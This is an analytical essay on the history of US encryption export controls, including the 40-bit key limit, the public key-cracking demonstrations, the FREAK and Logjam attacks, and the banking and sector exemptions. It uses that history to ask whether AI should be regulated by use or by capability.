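# Can use-based rules govern a general-purpose capability? The record of encryption controls and its lessons for AI regulation

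## Use rules, capability rules and the encryption test case

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, it was used almost entirely by armies and intelligence services. Computers, electronic banking and a surge in academic research then brought it into civilian use, and from that decade until 2000 the United States and its allies tried to control the spread of strong encryption. This was hard because a single program can protect a bank's transfers, a hospital's records, an army's orders and a smuggler's messages. Encryption is therefore a general-purpose capability, meaning one that serves very many uses, good and bad, in the same form. Large AI models are another, and legislators who want to regulate them have to decide whether to write rules about what people do with AI or about the models themselves. Both sides of that argument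 can find support in the history of encryption controls.

There is fairly strong evidence that the encryption controls went badly, but the further claim that governments cannot hold back a general capability and should regulate its uses instead needs separate support. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, calls the controls a cautionary tale. They very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but motivated users got it anyway, and there is some evidence that American software firms lost business to foreign rivals. William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration, takes a similar view in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* (2026), where he lists encryption among the technologies in which strict American controls sent buyers elsewhere. Neither concludes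 that governments should regulate uses. Writers such as Perault (2025) make that recommendation, but his *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, bases its argument on hammers, computers and internet protocols and does not mention encryption.

The opposite reading is that officials did try to sort encryption by use, but the distinctions did not hold. Diffie and Landau (2000) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that a system good enough for a billion-dollar funds transfer is "indistinguishable from one adequate to protect a top-secret message". Whitfield Diffie is one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, described below, and a long-standing critic of the controls. The security entrepreneur Dave Aitel generalised the point in *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI* (2020), after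 the Commerce Department restricted exports of software that picks out objects in aerial images. The same code might analyse medical scans or 3-D games without falling under the rule. Aitel argues that the more widely useful a technology is, the less a control on any one use of it can achieve.

Each reading has some support because the American system mixed the two approaches. It mainly controlled capability. A product that kept messages secret needed an arms-export licence if its encryption was too strong, which from 1992 meant, for most software, a key longer than 40 bits. Officials added exemptions that depended on the use or the customer, most importantly for banks. Neither approach was ever used alone, so the record is not a clean test of either.

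### Four kinds of rule

Whether a use-based rule applies depends on what a tool is used for. In Perault's example, the state punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer and leaves hammer makers alone. A sector-based rule is a use-based rule for one industry, usually from that industry's own regulator. For example, a banking regulator might tell lenders how they must treat loan applications, whether a clerk or a computer reads them.

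A capability-based rule applies according to what a tool can do, whatever its owner intends. Gun laws often work like this, allowing private citizens to own hunting rifles but not artillery. For AI, such a rule applies to the model, for instance to every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. An entity-based rule applies to a company because of its size or activity. Large banks, for example, face requirements that small banks don't, even when they sell the same products. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose treating the biggest AI developers the same way.

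Real laws combine these types, and a rule of one type can stand in for another. Diffie and Landau describe the limits on encryption strength as an attempt to separate military from civilian uses by a technical measure, much as a gun law might use calibre. Calibre works tolerably well because civilians have no use for artillery, but they had plenty of use for strong encryption.

### Encryption and AI models in outline

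An encryption system consists of an algorithm, a fixed series of mathematical steps, and a key, a number that the steps use along with the message. In one of the simplest schemes, the algorithm moves each letter forward in the alphabet and the key sets how far. With a key of 1, A becomes B and B becomes C, and the recipient moves each letter back by one. Designers assume that an eavesdropper knows the algorithm, since algorithms tend to leak, so secrecy has to depend on the key.

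An eavesdropper who finds no flaw in the algorithm can still try every key. A key of *n* bits, or binary digits, has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, and a computer that tested a million a second could test them all in under two weeks. The same computer would need nearly 2,300 years for the 56-bit keys, which are 65,536 times as numerous, and far longer than the age of the universe for 128-bit keys. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a 2001 briefing for Congress, acknowledges that other things also affect how hard a code is to break, but key length, a single number that an official can check, became the yardstick in the political debate.

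In secret-key encryption, the sender and the reader share a single key. The Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 1977 with a 56-bit key, works this way. Delivering the keys is difficult because every pair of correspondents needs its own, so a thousand people who all want to write to each other privately need 499,500 keys. Public-key encryption, which Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced in 1976, gives each person a public key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and a private key that is needed to decrypt those messages. A common version relies on the fact that a computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers but would take impractically long to recover them from the product. Public-key encryption let strangers communicate in secret without first meeting to exchange a key, and internet commerce came to depend on this.

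The uses of cryptography include confidentiality, which means keeping a message secret, and authentication, which means proving who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. American officials worried about confidentiality because it prevents eavesdroppers from reading messages, and they came to treat authentication much more leniently. The two uses are easy to define but harder to separate mathematically. Under one federal standard, a sender authenticates a message by encrypting it with the Data Encryption Standard and attaching the last piece of the result, at most 64 bits, to the readable text. The sender could have used the same algorithm to hide the message.

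Secrecy also depends on authentication, as the primer in the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress ordered, explains. If two people encrypt their conversation but cannot verify each other's identity, an intruder can pose as each to the other and read every message while passing it along.

The behaviour of the AI models now in dispute depends on their weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets by training a model on large amounts of data. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy, as Lawfare, a legal publication, points out. Most people instead send requests to a provider's servers, which run the model and return an answer. The provider can then watch what customers do and cut them off. Some developers publish the weights for download, which makes the model "open-weight". They cannot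 monitor how others use it, and others can strip out the safety features, as sceptics of open models stress in Just Security. Published weights can be copied and shared much as an encryption program can. Access through a server fits export law less neatly. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* (2026) raises the question of whether the export is the weights, the act of running the model, or the capability itself when customers anywhere can use a service at any time.

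### The two export lists

American law left people free to use any encryption they liked inside the United States. The controls applied at the border, through two lists with different purposes. The Munitions List covered arms and came under the State Department. The Commerce Control List covered civilian goods with military uses and came under the Commerce Department. Until 1983 all cryptographic products fell under the Munitions List, a legacy of the years when hardly anyone but governments bought them. The State Department decided which list governed a given product, and on cryptography it took advice from the National Security Agency, the service that intercepts foreign communications. The National Research Council set out the differences between the lists in 1996:

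| | Munitions List | Commerce Control List |
|---|---|---|
| What puts an item on the list | Its "inherently military" character; end use is irrelevant | Its technical performance |
| Permission to export | Usually an individual licence, in advance | Often a general licence, with no prior approval |
| Time allowed for a decision | No limit | 120 days |
| Equivalent products available abroad | The State Department may take them into account | The Commerce Department must take them into account |
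| Appeal to a judge | No | Yes |

In export law, the end use is the purpose an exported item serves, and the end user is the person who finally receives it. Under the Munitions List, a product's end use did not affect whether it needed a licence. The regulations covered any system "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", an almost purely capability-based rule. The use and the customer did affect the State Department's decision on a licence application. It granted each licence for a particular foreign recipient and a stated set of end uses, and the exporter had to write those restrictions into the sales contract.

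National security officials considered the Munitions List essential. The National Research Council reported that the list let them judge each export to any destination case by case, without the limits that civilian export law tied to countries, end users and end uses, and keep their reasons classified. The same features caused serious problems for software companies. Approval could take weeks or months, longer than many customers would wait. Companies also had to name the final customer, and manufacturers who sell through layers of resellers often don't know who that is.

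According to the National Research Council, which had talked to senior people in government, officials wanted to delay the worldwide spread of strong encryption and to monitor and influence what companies developed. Neither aim required the controls to stop the spread completely. Senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to read foreign communications would shrink in the long run whatever they did, so they counted a few years' delay as a success. Companies that hoped to export had to explain to the government how their products worked, so officials learned from applications even when they approved them. Critics who say the controls "failed" often mean that strong encryption spread in the end, which the officials running the controls had expected.

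Public-key cryptography appeared in 1976 and the Data Encryption Standard in 1977. In 1983 the State Department began to allow some exporters to supply several buyers under one licence, and by 1990 it had transferred control of products without confidentiality features to the Commerce Department. The 40-bit arrangement followed in 1992. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but left copies of the keys with government agencies. In 1996 the administration transferred control of most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and offered easier export of 56-bit products to companies that promised to build in key recovery, a spare key for the authorities. It dropped that condition for 56-bit products in September 1998, and in January 2000 it largely stopped using key length as the criterion for export controls.

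### Four tests for a control

A rule that tries to allow good uses of a general-purpose tool and stop bad ones has to be tested on four points: whether the regulator can tell the uses apart, whether it can keep the tool within the permitted uses, whether the rule reaches the people it was meant for, and who bears the burden.

Regulators need some visible sign to tell uses apart. A few cryptographic products were recognizably military, such as devices that identify aircraft to military radar and equipment built to military specifications that limit the radiation it leaks. Ordinary encryption software on an office computer has no such sign, and Diffie and Landau observe that it performs much the same in a general's office as in a banker's. When the product doesn't show how it will be used, the regulator has to rely on who the customer is or what the customer says.

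Limits on how a tool may be used have to be enforced after the sale. If a foreign buyer broke the terms of a munitions licence, the US government could prosecute, refuse the buyer all further American exports, or ask the buyer's own government to step in, and the exporter could sue for breach of contract. The National Research Council judged these remedies cumbersome, uncertain and slow, though it noted that they were used. They all depend on someone noticing the breach and identifying the offender, which is reasonable to expect with a crate of equipment but not with a file that anyone can copy.

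The effectiveness of encryption controls depends on whom they are meant to target, and the stated targets changed. The controls began as a way to protect intelligence gathering on foreign governments, but during the 1990s officials defending them in public increasingly cited terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. Weak encryption in mass-market software could considerably help an agency that sifts huge volumes of foreign traffic, but it helps much less against a criminal with a strong reason to look for something better. Effectiveness also depends on foreign availability, meaning whether buyers can get an equivalent product from a country that does not control it. Diffie and Landau point out that the law on military exports made no provision for this, so officials could block a sale even when the customer would buy the same thing elsewhere.

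Export controls can affect domestic users as well as foreign ones. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Building a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive, and selling it made clear to foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Many companies therefore sold the weaker product to everybody, which left Americans with less protection even though no law restricted the encryption they could use. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Clinton administration chose export controls as an indirect way to influence which encryption products people could get at home.

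## Limits on key length

The weaker product that many American companies sold to everybody usually had a 40-bit key. That figure dates from 1992, when the government reached an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, about programs sold to the general public. A program that met a short list of technical conditions moved automatically from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. The National Research Council explains that the government then reviewed it only once, which made it far easier to sell abroad. The conditions covered only what the program could do, so officials could check them without knowing who would buy it or what they would use it for.

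### The 1992 conditions

To qualify, a program had to scramble data with RC2 or RC4, two secret-key algorithms owned by RSA Data Security, and the key had to be 40 bits long. A program that contained both algorithms could not run the same data through one and then the other. The State Department also limited how two programs agreed on the 40-bit key. Usually one program sends the key to the other under public-key encryption, and for this the public key could have at most 512 bits. Programs that used secret-key encryption for this step had a limit of 64 bits. A 512-bit public key is much weaker than a secret key of the same length, because mathematicians know much quicker ways to attack it than trying every value. The common type contains a number of about 155 digits, and anyone who finds the two primes that multiply to give that number can read whatever the key protected.

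The remaining conditions dealt with tampering. The product had to prevent users and other programs from altering the encryption or the handling of keys, since a buyer abroad could otherwise have lengthened the key. The department generally released only the compiled program, which is hard to modify, and kept the source code, the version programmers read and edit, on the Munitions List. To check a vendor's claims, officials sent it test data and a random key. The vendor encrypted the data with its product and returned the result, and the product passed if this matched the answer officials already had.

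These rules appeared in a State Department newsletter, and the department could change them without inviting public comment. Even so, they were clear to vendors, which was rare in munitions licensing. The National Research Council noted the usual drawback of a clear rule: companies tend to go right up to the limit and look for ways around it. To guard against one workaround, officials controlled some products that contained no encryption. The State Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) treated any program with a socket for a user's own encryption module as an encryption product, although the regulations never mentioned such programs. This was awkward for software makers, because general-purpose sockets also let customers add file compression or backups. One large vendor was reluctant even to build its software from separate internal parts, in case a skilled person found where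 the encryption module connected and replaced it.

The council's committee found no specific analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise among all the parties. Many people outside government assumed that the NSA could easily break anything it allowed out of the country. The committee pointed out that anyone who reasons this way can never accept a limit the agency has agreed to.

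A limit on key length can satisfy both intelligence officials and honest users only if some keys are short enough for the NSA to break but too long for anyone else to break. Keys of 40 bits may have met that condition in 1992, but they no longer did by the summer of 1995.

### How the limits aged

That summer Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, took up a challenge posted on the internet to decrypt a recorded message. The message was an order form, with an invented name and address, that a Netscape browser had sent to the company's own shop in "secure" mode with a 40-bit RC4 key. Doligez used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers at three French institutions to try keys, mostly on borrowed computer time. He found the right one after eight days, having tried a little more than half of the possible keys. The National Research Council reports his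 conclusion that exportable encryption could not withstand attacks by amateurs, since many people had access to as much computing power as he did.

Netscape replied that such an attack would cost $10,000 or more in computing time for each session. Five months later Andrew Twyman, an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, carried out the same attack on a single graphics computer. According to Nextgov's *Following break-in, security of exportable Navigator questioned* (1996), the machine cost $83,000 and took less than eight days. The company that lent it to him put the cost of breaking one session at $584.

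Twyman's machine tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed it would have taken about 15 days to try every 40-bit key, and on average half that to find the right one. Trying every 56-bit key, the length used by the Data Encryption Standard, would have taken about 2,750 years, so anyone judging by that machine would have thought the standard safe for a very long time.

Faster attacks soon followed. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit challenge message from RSA Data Security in under three and a half hours (Goldberg 1997, *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*). He used about 250 idle university computers to test 100 billion keys an hour. The decrypted message was advice to use a longer key. He added that students and employees at many large institutions could use similar computing power at little cost.

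These searches all used general-purpose computers, and officials assumed the same kind of machine when they argued that the police could not break 56-bit encryption. In June 1997 William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, told a House committee that a $3 million Cray supercomputer would need 7,000 years to break a message with a 64-bit key. Early in 1998 Robert Litt of the Justice Department told a Senate subcommittee that breaking a single 56-bit message had taken 14,000 computers more than four months, and that the FBI had no such computing power.

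The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine to show that 56-bit keys could be broken by trying possible keys. An ordinary personal computer controlled about 1,500 custom chips, which eliminated nearly all the wrong keys and sent the few plausible ones back to the computer for checking. In July 1998 the machine won an RSA Data Security contest by finding a 56-bit key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possibilities. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) gives the budget as $210,000, and the final cost was under $250,000. The core team had fewer than ten people, none of whom worked on the project full-time.

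The last two columns of the table give the time each effort would have needed, at the speed it achieved, to try every key at the two lengths that mattered in export policy. These times are approximate because some algorithms take more work per key than others.

| Date | Equipment | Keys per second | All 40-bit keys | All 56-bit keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | About 800,000 | 16 days | 2,900 years |
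| January 1996 | One $83,000 graphics computer | 830,000 | 15 days | 2,750 years |
| January 1997 | About 250 idle university computers | 28 million | 11 hours | 82 years |
| July 1998 | One purpose-built machine, under $250,000 | 89 billion | 12 seconds | 9 days |

Ordinary improvement in computers accounts for only part of this. The jump between 1996 and 1998 was equivalent to nearly 17 bits of key length, and most of it came from replacing general-purpose chips with custom ones. Crowell may well have been right about the Cray, but a determined attacker would not have bought one. The publicity also understated what a quiet attacker could do. Diffie remarked in EFF's press release that nobody can conceal a vast collaboration over the internet, so it is no use against real secrets, but a search machine in a back room can be used against them.

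Attackers also learned more about the algorithms. *Re: SSL challenge* (1995), a message on the cypherpunks mailing list, where privacy-minded programmers discussed these experiments, pointed out that RC4 was a trade secret when the government approved it for export. Somebody later posted the algorithm anonymously, and anyone with enough computers could then attempt a key search that only a few people could attempt before.

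A fixed limit on key length allows less protection as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, a key must gain one bit every 18 months to remain as expensive to break. If its length stays the same for ten years, an attack becomes about 100 times cheaper. Cryptographers knew this. In 1996, a group of experts recommended keys of at least 90 bits for anyone with data to protect for the next 20 years. Bruce Schneier later wrote about EFF's machine in Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine. He observed that forecasts of its falling cost, made from the late 1970s onwards, had proved accurate, and that the real news was how long officials had denied such a machine was possible.

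The government could have tied the limit to the price of computing, but it changed the limit in steps instead. Legislators who set compute thresholds for AI models face the same choice. The government dropped the key-recovery condition on 56-bit products only in September 1998, two months after EFF's machine broke a 56-bit key. At that time, between a third and a half of encryption products on the world market used the Data Encryption Standard.

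Whether ageing made the limit a failure depends on whose purposes are considered. The limit became a better way of keeping foreign messages readable each year, because breaking 40-bit keys became cheaper for the NSA. But it also became cheaper for criminals, competitors and foreign intelligence services. The people most exposed were those who relied on the exportable products, many of whom lived in the United States.

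### Weaker products at home

Netscape sold a boxed version of its Navigator browser in the United States and Canada that used 128-bit keys by default when it connected to an American site. It also offered a version over the internet, which had to meet the export conditions because people abroad could download it. Downloading was so much more convenient than buying a box that this weaker version became far more common than the boxed one, even inside the United States.

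Microsoft took another route with version 4 of Windows NT, its operating system for businesses. It got permission to build in an interface for encryption modules, then shipped the system worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace the module with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected that many would not, and most people leave default settings alone. A third company, which the council does not name, sold its main product as a kit of parts for customers to assemble. It never found a commercially sensible way to include strong encryption in that product and still export it, so its American customers did not get strong encryption.

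Writing two versions with different key lengths was fairly cheap, but marketing, manufacturing, supporting and maintaining both was expensive, and some business software ran on as many as 50 kinds of computer. Manufacturers already adapt their products to foreign plugs, safety standards and languages, and the council accepted up to a point that export controls were a similar cost. But it argued that a separate American version paid for itself only when home demand for strong encryption was high enough, which seldom happened, and that companies could adapt to a known voltage more easily than to unpredictable licensing decisions.

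An American with the strong version had full protection only when the other party had it too. Microsoft's *Cryptography Export Restrictions*, part of its guide for Windows 2000 administrators, warned that any exchange between a strong and an exportable product would be encrypted only at the strength of the weaker one. It advised companies to use exportable technology only for information of relatively low value. A multinational company could therefore have 128-bit encryption at its headquarters but 40-bit encryption on every message to a foreign customer, and an intruder would attack those messages.

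It is hard to say how much of the weakness of domestic encryption came from export policy. The National Research Council found that few people anywhere used encryption in 1996, and attributed this to some mixture of the controls and a general lack of interest in security. It concluded, however, that the controls had weakened the encryption in many products sold in the United States. The FBI told the council's committee that the controls had quite possibly reduced domestic sales of encryption products and slowed their spread. The FBI saw this as an advantage because it wanted to be able to read criminals' messages.

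### Export options in web software

When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the website a list of the encryption methods it can use, and the site picks one. Netscape designed the original protocol, or set of rules, for this exchange, and its successor, Transport Layer Security (TLS), still protects web traffic. In the 1990s the list had to include methods weak enough to export, so the designers added options with short keys, including public keys of no more than 512 bits, the same figure as in the 1992 conditions. After the government relaxed the limits in 2000, the next version of TLS formally retired the export options, but many software makers and website operators kept them so that older programs could still connect.

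Security specialists knew about the leftover weak encryption options but thought them harmless, for reasons that Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, gave in *Attack of the week* (2015). A browser and a site that both support strong encryption are supposed to choose it. Specialists also believed that hardly any sites still offered the weak options. Finally, breaking a 512-bit key was possible but seemed too laborious to repeat for every connection.

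All three assumptions turned out to be wrong. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) describes tests that sent widely used TLS programs messages in an order the rules forbid. A correct program should break off the connection, but several carried on, which made possible the attack that became known as FREAK in March 2015. An attacker who controls part of the network between a browser and a site alters the browser's opening request so that the site takes the browser for an old export-grade product and sends a 512-bit key. The browser never asked for a weak key but accepts it because of the error. The attacker factors the key into its two primes and can then read or change everything that passes, while the browser still reports a secure connection. Many sites reused the same weak key for days, so the attacker did not have to repeat the work each time. The researchers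 broke such keys within hours on rented computers.

Beurdouche and colleagues report that more than 25% of secure web servers still accepted the export option. Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) gives the figure on the day of the announcement as 26.3% of all such servers and 9.6% of those among the million most popular sites. An attack also needed a faulty browser, but most phone browsers and a majority of desktop browsers had the fault. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers broke the export-grade key of the NSA's public website for about $100, which allowed them to insert content into the site but gave them no access to the agency's network.

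Two months later another team published Logjam, an attack on Diffie and Hellman's own method of agreeing on a key. The two sides of a Diffie–Hellman exchange calculate with a large prime number that need not be secret, and in the export-grade version this prime had at most 512 bits. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular, or about 45,000, would accept the export-grade version. Most of these used one of two primes that had come with their server software. After a week of computing on each prime, the researchers could break any individual connection that relied on it in about 70 seconds. A third attack, DROWN, followed in March 2016 and affected 25% of popular sites, according to *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, a set of slides by Nadia Heninger, who had worked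 on the earlier two attacks.

Researchers carried out these attacks as demonstrations, and the practical danger was more limited than the percentages suggest. An attacker first has to intercept the connection between the browser and the site. Virus Bulletin thought this would deter ordinary cybercriminals but suit a government seeking intelligence.

The export rules were only partly to blame. FREAK also depended on programming errors, and site operators had had 15 years to switch off the old options. The rules are more closely connected to Logjam, because the fault lay in the protocol itself. Its designers had given export-grade and full-strength exchanges the same format, and the site's signed reply did not record which it had chosen, so a browser that had asked for strong encryption could not tell that it was getting the weak kind. In a later talk, *A Retrospective on the Use of Export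 Cryptography*, Adrian (2016) argued that the regulations had weakened the protocol so much that they directly harmed people using modern encryption.

The repairs were quick by comparison. The share of servers with browser-trusted certificates that were vulnerable to FREAK fell from 36.7% to 6.5% in Censys' later scans. After Logjam, the main browsers began to refuse short Diffie–Hellman primes, and Google removed finite-field Diffie–Hellman from Chrome.

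## Exemptions for approved uses

Alongside the 40-bit limit, officials exempted encryption that served purposes they approved of, and many exempt products had no limit on their strength. These exemptions are the closest the American record comes to regulating encryption by use. Some depended on what the encryption did, such as checking a password. Others depended on who used it, and by the end of 1998 the eligible users included banks, insurers, hospitals, online shops and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

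### Exemptions by function

*Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*, a 1996 guide by the export lawyers Altman and McGlone, lists nine exceptions to the State Department's control of cryptography. Products that fitted an exception came under the Commerce Department's easier rules. The access control exception covered equipment such as cash machines, which encrypt a customer's PIN, if it could not encrypt files or text for any other purpose. The data authentication exception had a similar restriction, and covered products that calculate a short code to show that nobody has altered a text, or that confirm who a user is. Another exception covered pay-television receivers, which decrypt programmes for subscribers.

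These exceptions depended on the purpose of the encryption, and none of them mentioned key length or named an algorithm. Altman and McGlone report that the NSA and the Commerce Department still typically asked how strong a product's encryption was, because very strong encryption for a simple job could suggest that the maker had another use in mind.

The National Research Council explains that officials made the exceptions because they thought the benefits of easily available authentication outweighed the drawbacks. That reasoning was sound enough, but authentication and confidentiality often came in one product and sometimes ran on the same code.

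Kerberos was mainly a system for authentication, or verifying who is using the computers on a network. The rules favoured this use, but Kerberos could also keep data secret. It included a library that other programs could use to encrypt data, and its remote-login program could encrypt the whole connection. Only a small amount of the code was for secrecy, but authentication and secrecy both relied on the same module, which ran the Data Encryption Standard. Users normally got Kerberos as source code over the internet so that they could adapt it to many kinds of computer, and anyone with the source code could use the module to encrypt whatever they liked.

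Most sites that offered Kerberos therefore removed the cryptographic module from the source code before publishing it, along with every call to the module, including those used only for authentication. The system people downloaded was not secure, even though the government had no objection to them having authentication.

The State Department might have been willing to release a version that could authenticate but not encrypt, but the National Research Council's committee knew of nobody who had obtained a formal decision on the question. Another company told the committee that it had removed all cryptography from a product, including authentication, because of the hurdles it expected. The committee found that many vendors either did not know about the exemptions or did not believe they led to quick approval. So the distinction failed partly because the two functions shared code and partly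 because companies did not trust officials to apply it. It worked better for cash machines, whose users cannot access the algorithm inside.

The State Department controlled programs that merely accepted plug-in encryption because it believed they had a latent cryptographic ability. A similar practice continued under the Commerce Department, and PECSENC (1999), the President's Export Council Subcommittee on Encryption, objected to it. This advisory body included exporters, manufacturers, privacy groups and law enforcement officials. Its chairman, William Crowell, had defended the controls before Congress as deputy director of the NSA and now ran Cylink, a security company. PECSENC complained that an application needed government review if it merely called on encryption software elsewhere in the computer. An experienced programmer could easily add such calls without knowing how the encryption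 worked, and foreign programmers could read the same published specifications and needed no review.

PECSENC also pointed to uses that fit none of the existing categories. A network administrator who configures a remote machine needs an encrypted connection, and a system that detects intruders needs to hide its reports from them. Both uses require confidentiality, but neither lets two users of the network exchange secret messages. PECSENC asked the government to extend the authentication exemption to cover them.

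### Banks and American subsidiaries

The munitions regulations had a separate exemption for equipment designed for banking or money transactions and restricted to them, such as cash machines, shop payment terminals and devices that encrypt transfers between banks. It covered encryption of any strength. The National Research Council gives two reasons: national security officials accepted that the world's financial system needed strong protection, and banks were the main buyers of encryption when the government wrote the exemption.

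Banks also wanted to protect ordinary correspondence, which the written exemption did not cover, and the government generally gave them licences for this too. Foreign and American banks, stockbrokers and insurance companies could get encryption stronger than 40 bits for internal messages and messages to other banks, even when these did not concern money transfers. Officials treated American-controlled companies the same way. They often approved 56-bit products for these customers and sometimes longer keys, but no regulation set out the practice, and officials still reviewed each sale individually.

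Vendors found the category of American-controlled companies especially hard to use. Under the government's ownership guidelines, for example, a company was presumed to be foreign-controlled if foreigners held 25% of the voting shares and no American held as much. The guidelines needed much interpretation, and a vendor often could not find out in advance whether a customer qualified. In one case the committee heard about, Chinese nationals apparently broke into a multinational company's customer support office in China and copied papers and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it harder to install encryption there because a Chinese company owned the site.

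The committee discussed putting these informal practices into the regulations and adding "vertical" exemptions for other industries, such as health care and manufacturing. It suggested that large foreign companies might also qualify, since they would be the biggest customers and the most likely to act responsibly. With clear categories, users would know what protection they could have, and vendors could better judge the size of a market. The government did something close to this in 1998.

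Exemptions for approved uses began with banking. In its May 1997 press release *Encryption Exports Approved for Electronic Commerce*, the Commerce Department promised to allow exports of home-banking software with keys of any length. It also exempted software made specifically for financial use from the promise of key recovery that it then usually required from exporters of 56-bit products, because banks already had explicit legal obligations and had consistently given the police access to transaction records when properly asked. The exemption therefore depended on existing bank regulation as well as on the harmlessness of banking.

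Other approvals followed quickly. Later in May, Pretty Good Privacy (1997), a maker of encryption software, announced that it could send 128-bit products to the overseas offices of the largest American companies. These approvals were for individual vendors, and a general rule for banks took another 16 months.

### The September 1998 rule

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998), which took effect on 22 September, set different conditions for products that could do only one job and products that could do many. The bureau ran civilian export controls for the Commerce Department. In both cases, a vendor had to submit the product for one technical review and could then export it without promising key recovery or applying for a licence each time.

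The lighter conditions applied to products that were restricted by design to financial transactions and "not easily diverted to other end-uses". The rule describes programs that encrypt only certain fields, such as the merchant's identity, the customer's name and address, the goods purchased and the method of payment, and that check what is entered in them. These limits make it hard to use the programs to send other secret messages. Vendors could export these products with keys of any length to almost anyone, in every country except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

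A general-purpose program can encrypt anything, so the rule restricted who could receive it and what they could use it for. Vendors could supply such programs, again with keys of any length, to banks and other financial institutions in 44 listed countries and territories, and to their branches elsewhere. The rule excluded voice products. The banks could use the programs for business financial communications and for dealings with their customers, but the customers could not use them to communicate with each other. Banks in most other countries could buy the same products under a licence, and the bureau promised to look favourably on applications if it had no concerns about the country or the bank.

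The country list included small places such as Anguilla and the Seychelles, as well as Kenya, but not Mexico, South Africa or South Korea. Even so, according to *Encryption*, a chapter of the Bureau of Export Administration's 1999 report on foreign policy controls, the exemption affected exports to the 100 largest banks in the world and almost 70% of the world's financial institutions.

The rule identified banks largely by who supervised them. An American bank had to be supervised by a federal or state banking authority, and a foreign bank by its own country's. The bureau therefore did not have to inspect foreign banks itself or judge which were reputable. A bank's affiliates also qualified if they processed data solely for that bank.

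Officials learned much less about use from the technical review. At a White House briefing, William Reinsch, then under secretary of commerce, described the review as a check on whether a product was what its maker said it was (USIS, *Transcript*, 1998). That was nearly all officials needed to know about a program that could encrypt only payment details, but if the program was general-purpose, the review could not show whether a bank would keep to the conditions.

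### Insurers, hospitals and shops

At that briefing, on 16 September 1998, Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would extend its treatment of banks to several other sectors. The rule appeared on 31 December in the official gazette, the Federal Register (1998). It combined the exemptions into a single licence exception, with separate conditions for each kind of customer. All the customers in the table except online merchants could receive general-purpose encryption with keys of any length. Online merchants could receive only software for connections between a customer's computer and a server, or software specially designed for online sales.

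| Customer | Where | Permitted use | Main exclusions | Vendor reports to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign subsidiaries of US companies | Everywhere except the seven barred countries | Internal company business, including the development of new products | Transfer to anyone else without permission | None |
| Banks, brokers and insurers | Listed countries, and their branches elsewhere except the seven | Financial communications, including those with customers | Messages between customers | None |
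| Health and medical bodies | Listed countries | Health and medical transactions | Foreign drug and biochemical manufacturers, foreign military medical services, messages between customers | Required |
| Online merchants | Listed countries | Buying and selling goods and software, and related services | Foreign governments, arms manufacturers, messages between customers | Required |

The exclusions reflect the worries of intelligence officials. Reinsch said the government left out arms makers and distributors for "obvious reasons". It probably excluded drug and biochemical companies because some of their expertise is also useful in a weapons programme. Excluded customers could still apply for individual licences.

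American subsidiaries had the most freedom. They could receive source code, chips and programming tools, which other customers in the table generally could not. They could also use them in new products, although those products then came under American export rules too. The government also promised to consider licence applications favourably for "strategic partners", such as subcontractors and joint ventures, when they needed encryption to protect an American company's information. This policy would have helped with sites like the Chinese-owned support office.

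The merchants' conditions were the most detailed because shopping is much harder to define than banking. The rule's examples of permitted uses included taking orders and payments, sending copies of invoices, showing shipping schedules and selling airline tickets. A manufacturer working under contract could also look up a trading partner's stock levels. Prohibited uses included general messaging, collaborative engineering, data storage and remote computing. A company could thus use 128-bit encryption to order a part from its supplier, but its engineers needed some other permission or a weaker product to discuss the part's design with that supplier. Legislators who list high-risk uses of AI have to draw similar boundaries between overlapping activities.

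### How a browser recognised an approved organisation

A sector rule was fairly easy to apply to a machine in a bank's computer room. Online banking was harder because half of the encryption happens on the customer's computer, in an ordinary browser. A server with strong encryption would not help if the browser supported only 40-bit keys. If officials allowed strong browsers abroad, people could use them to communicate with anyone, and the restriction to banks would be ineffective.

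In 1997, Netscape and Microsoft got permission to export browsers that worked around the limits on strong encryption. Microsoft called the method Server-Gated Cryptography, and Netscape called it International Step-Up. The University of Cambridge's *Server Gated Cryptography* explains that both companies' export browsers contained strong encryption code that was disabled by default and that only certain kinds of website could switch on.

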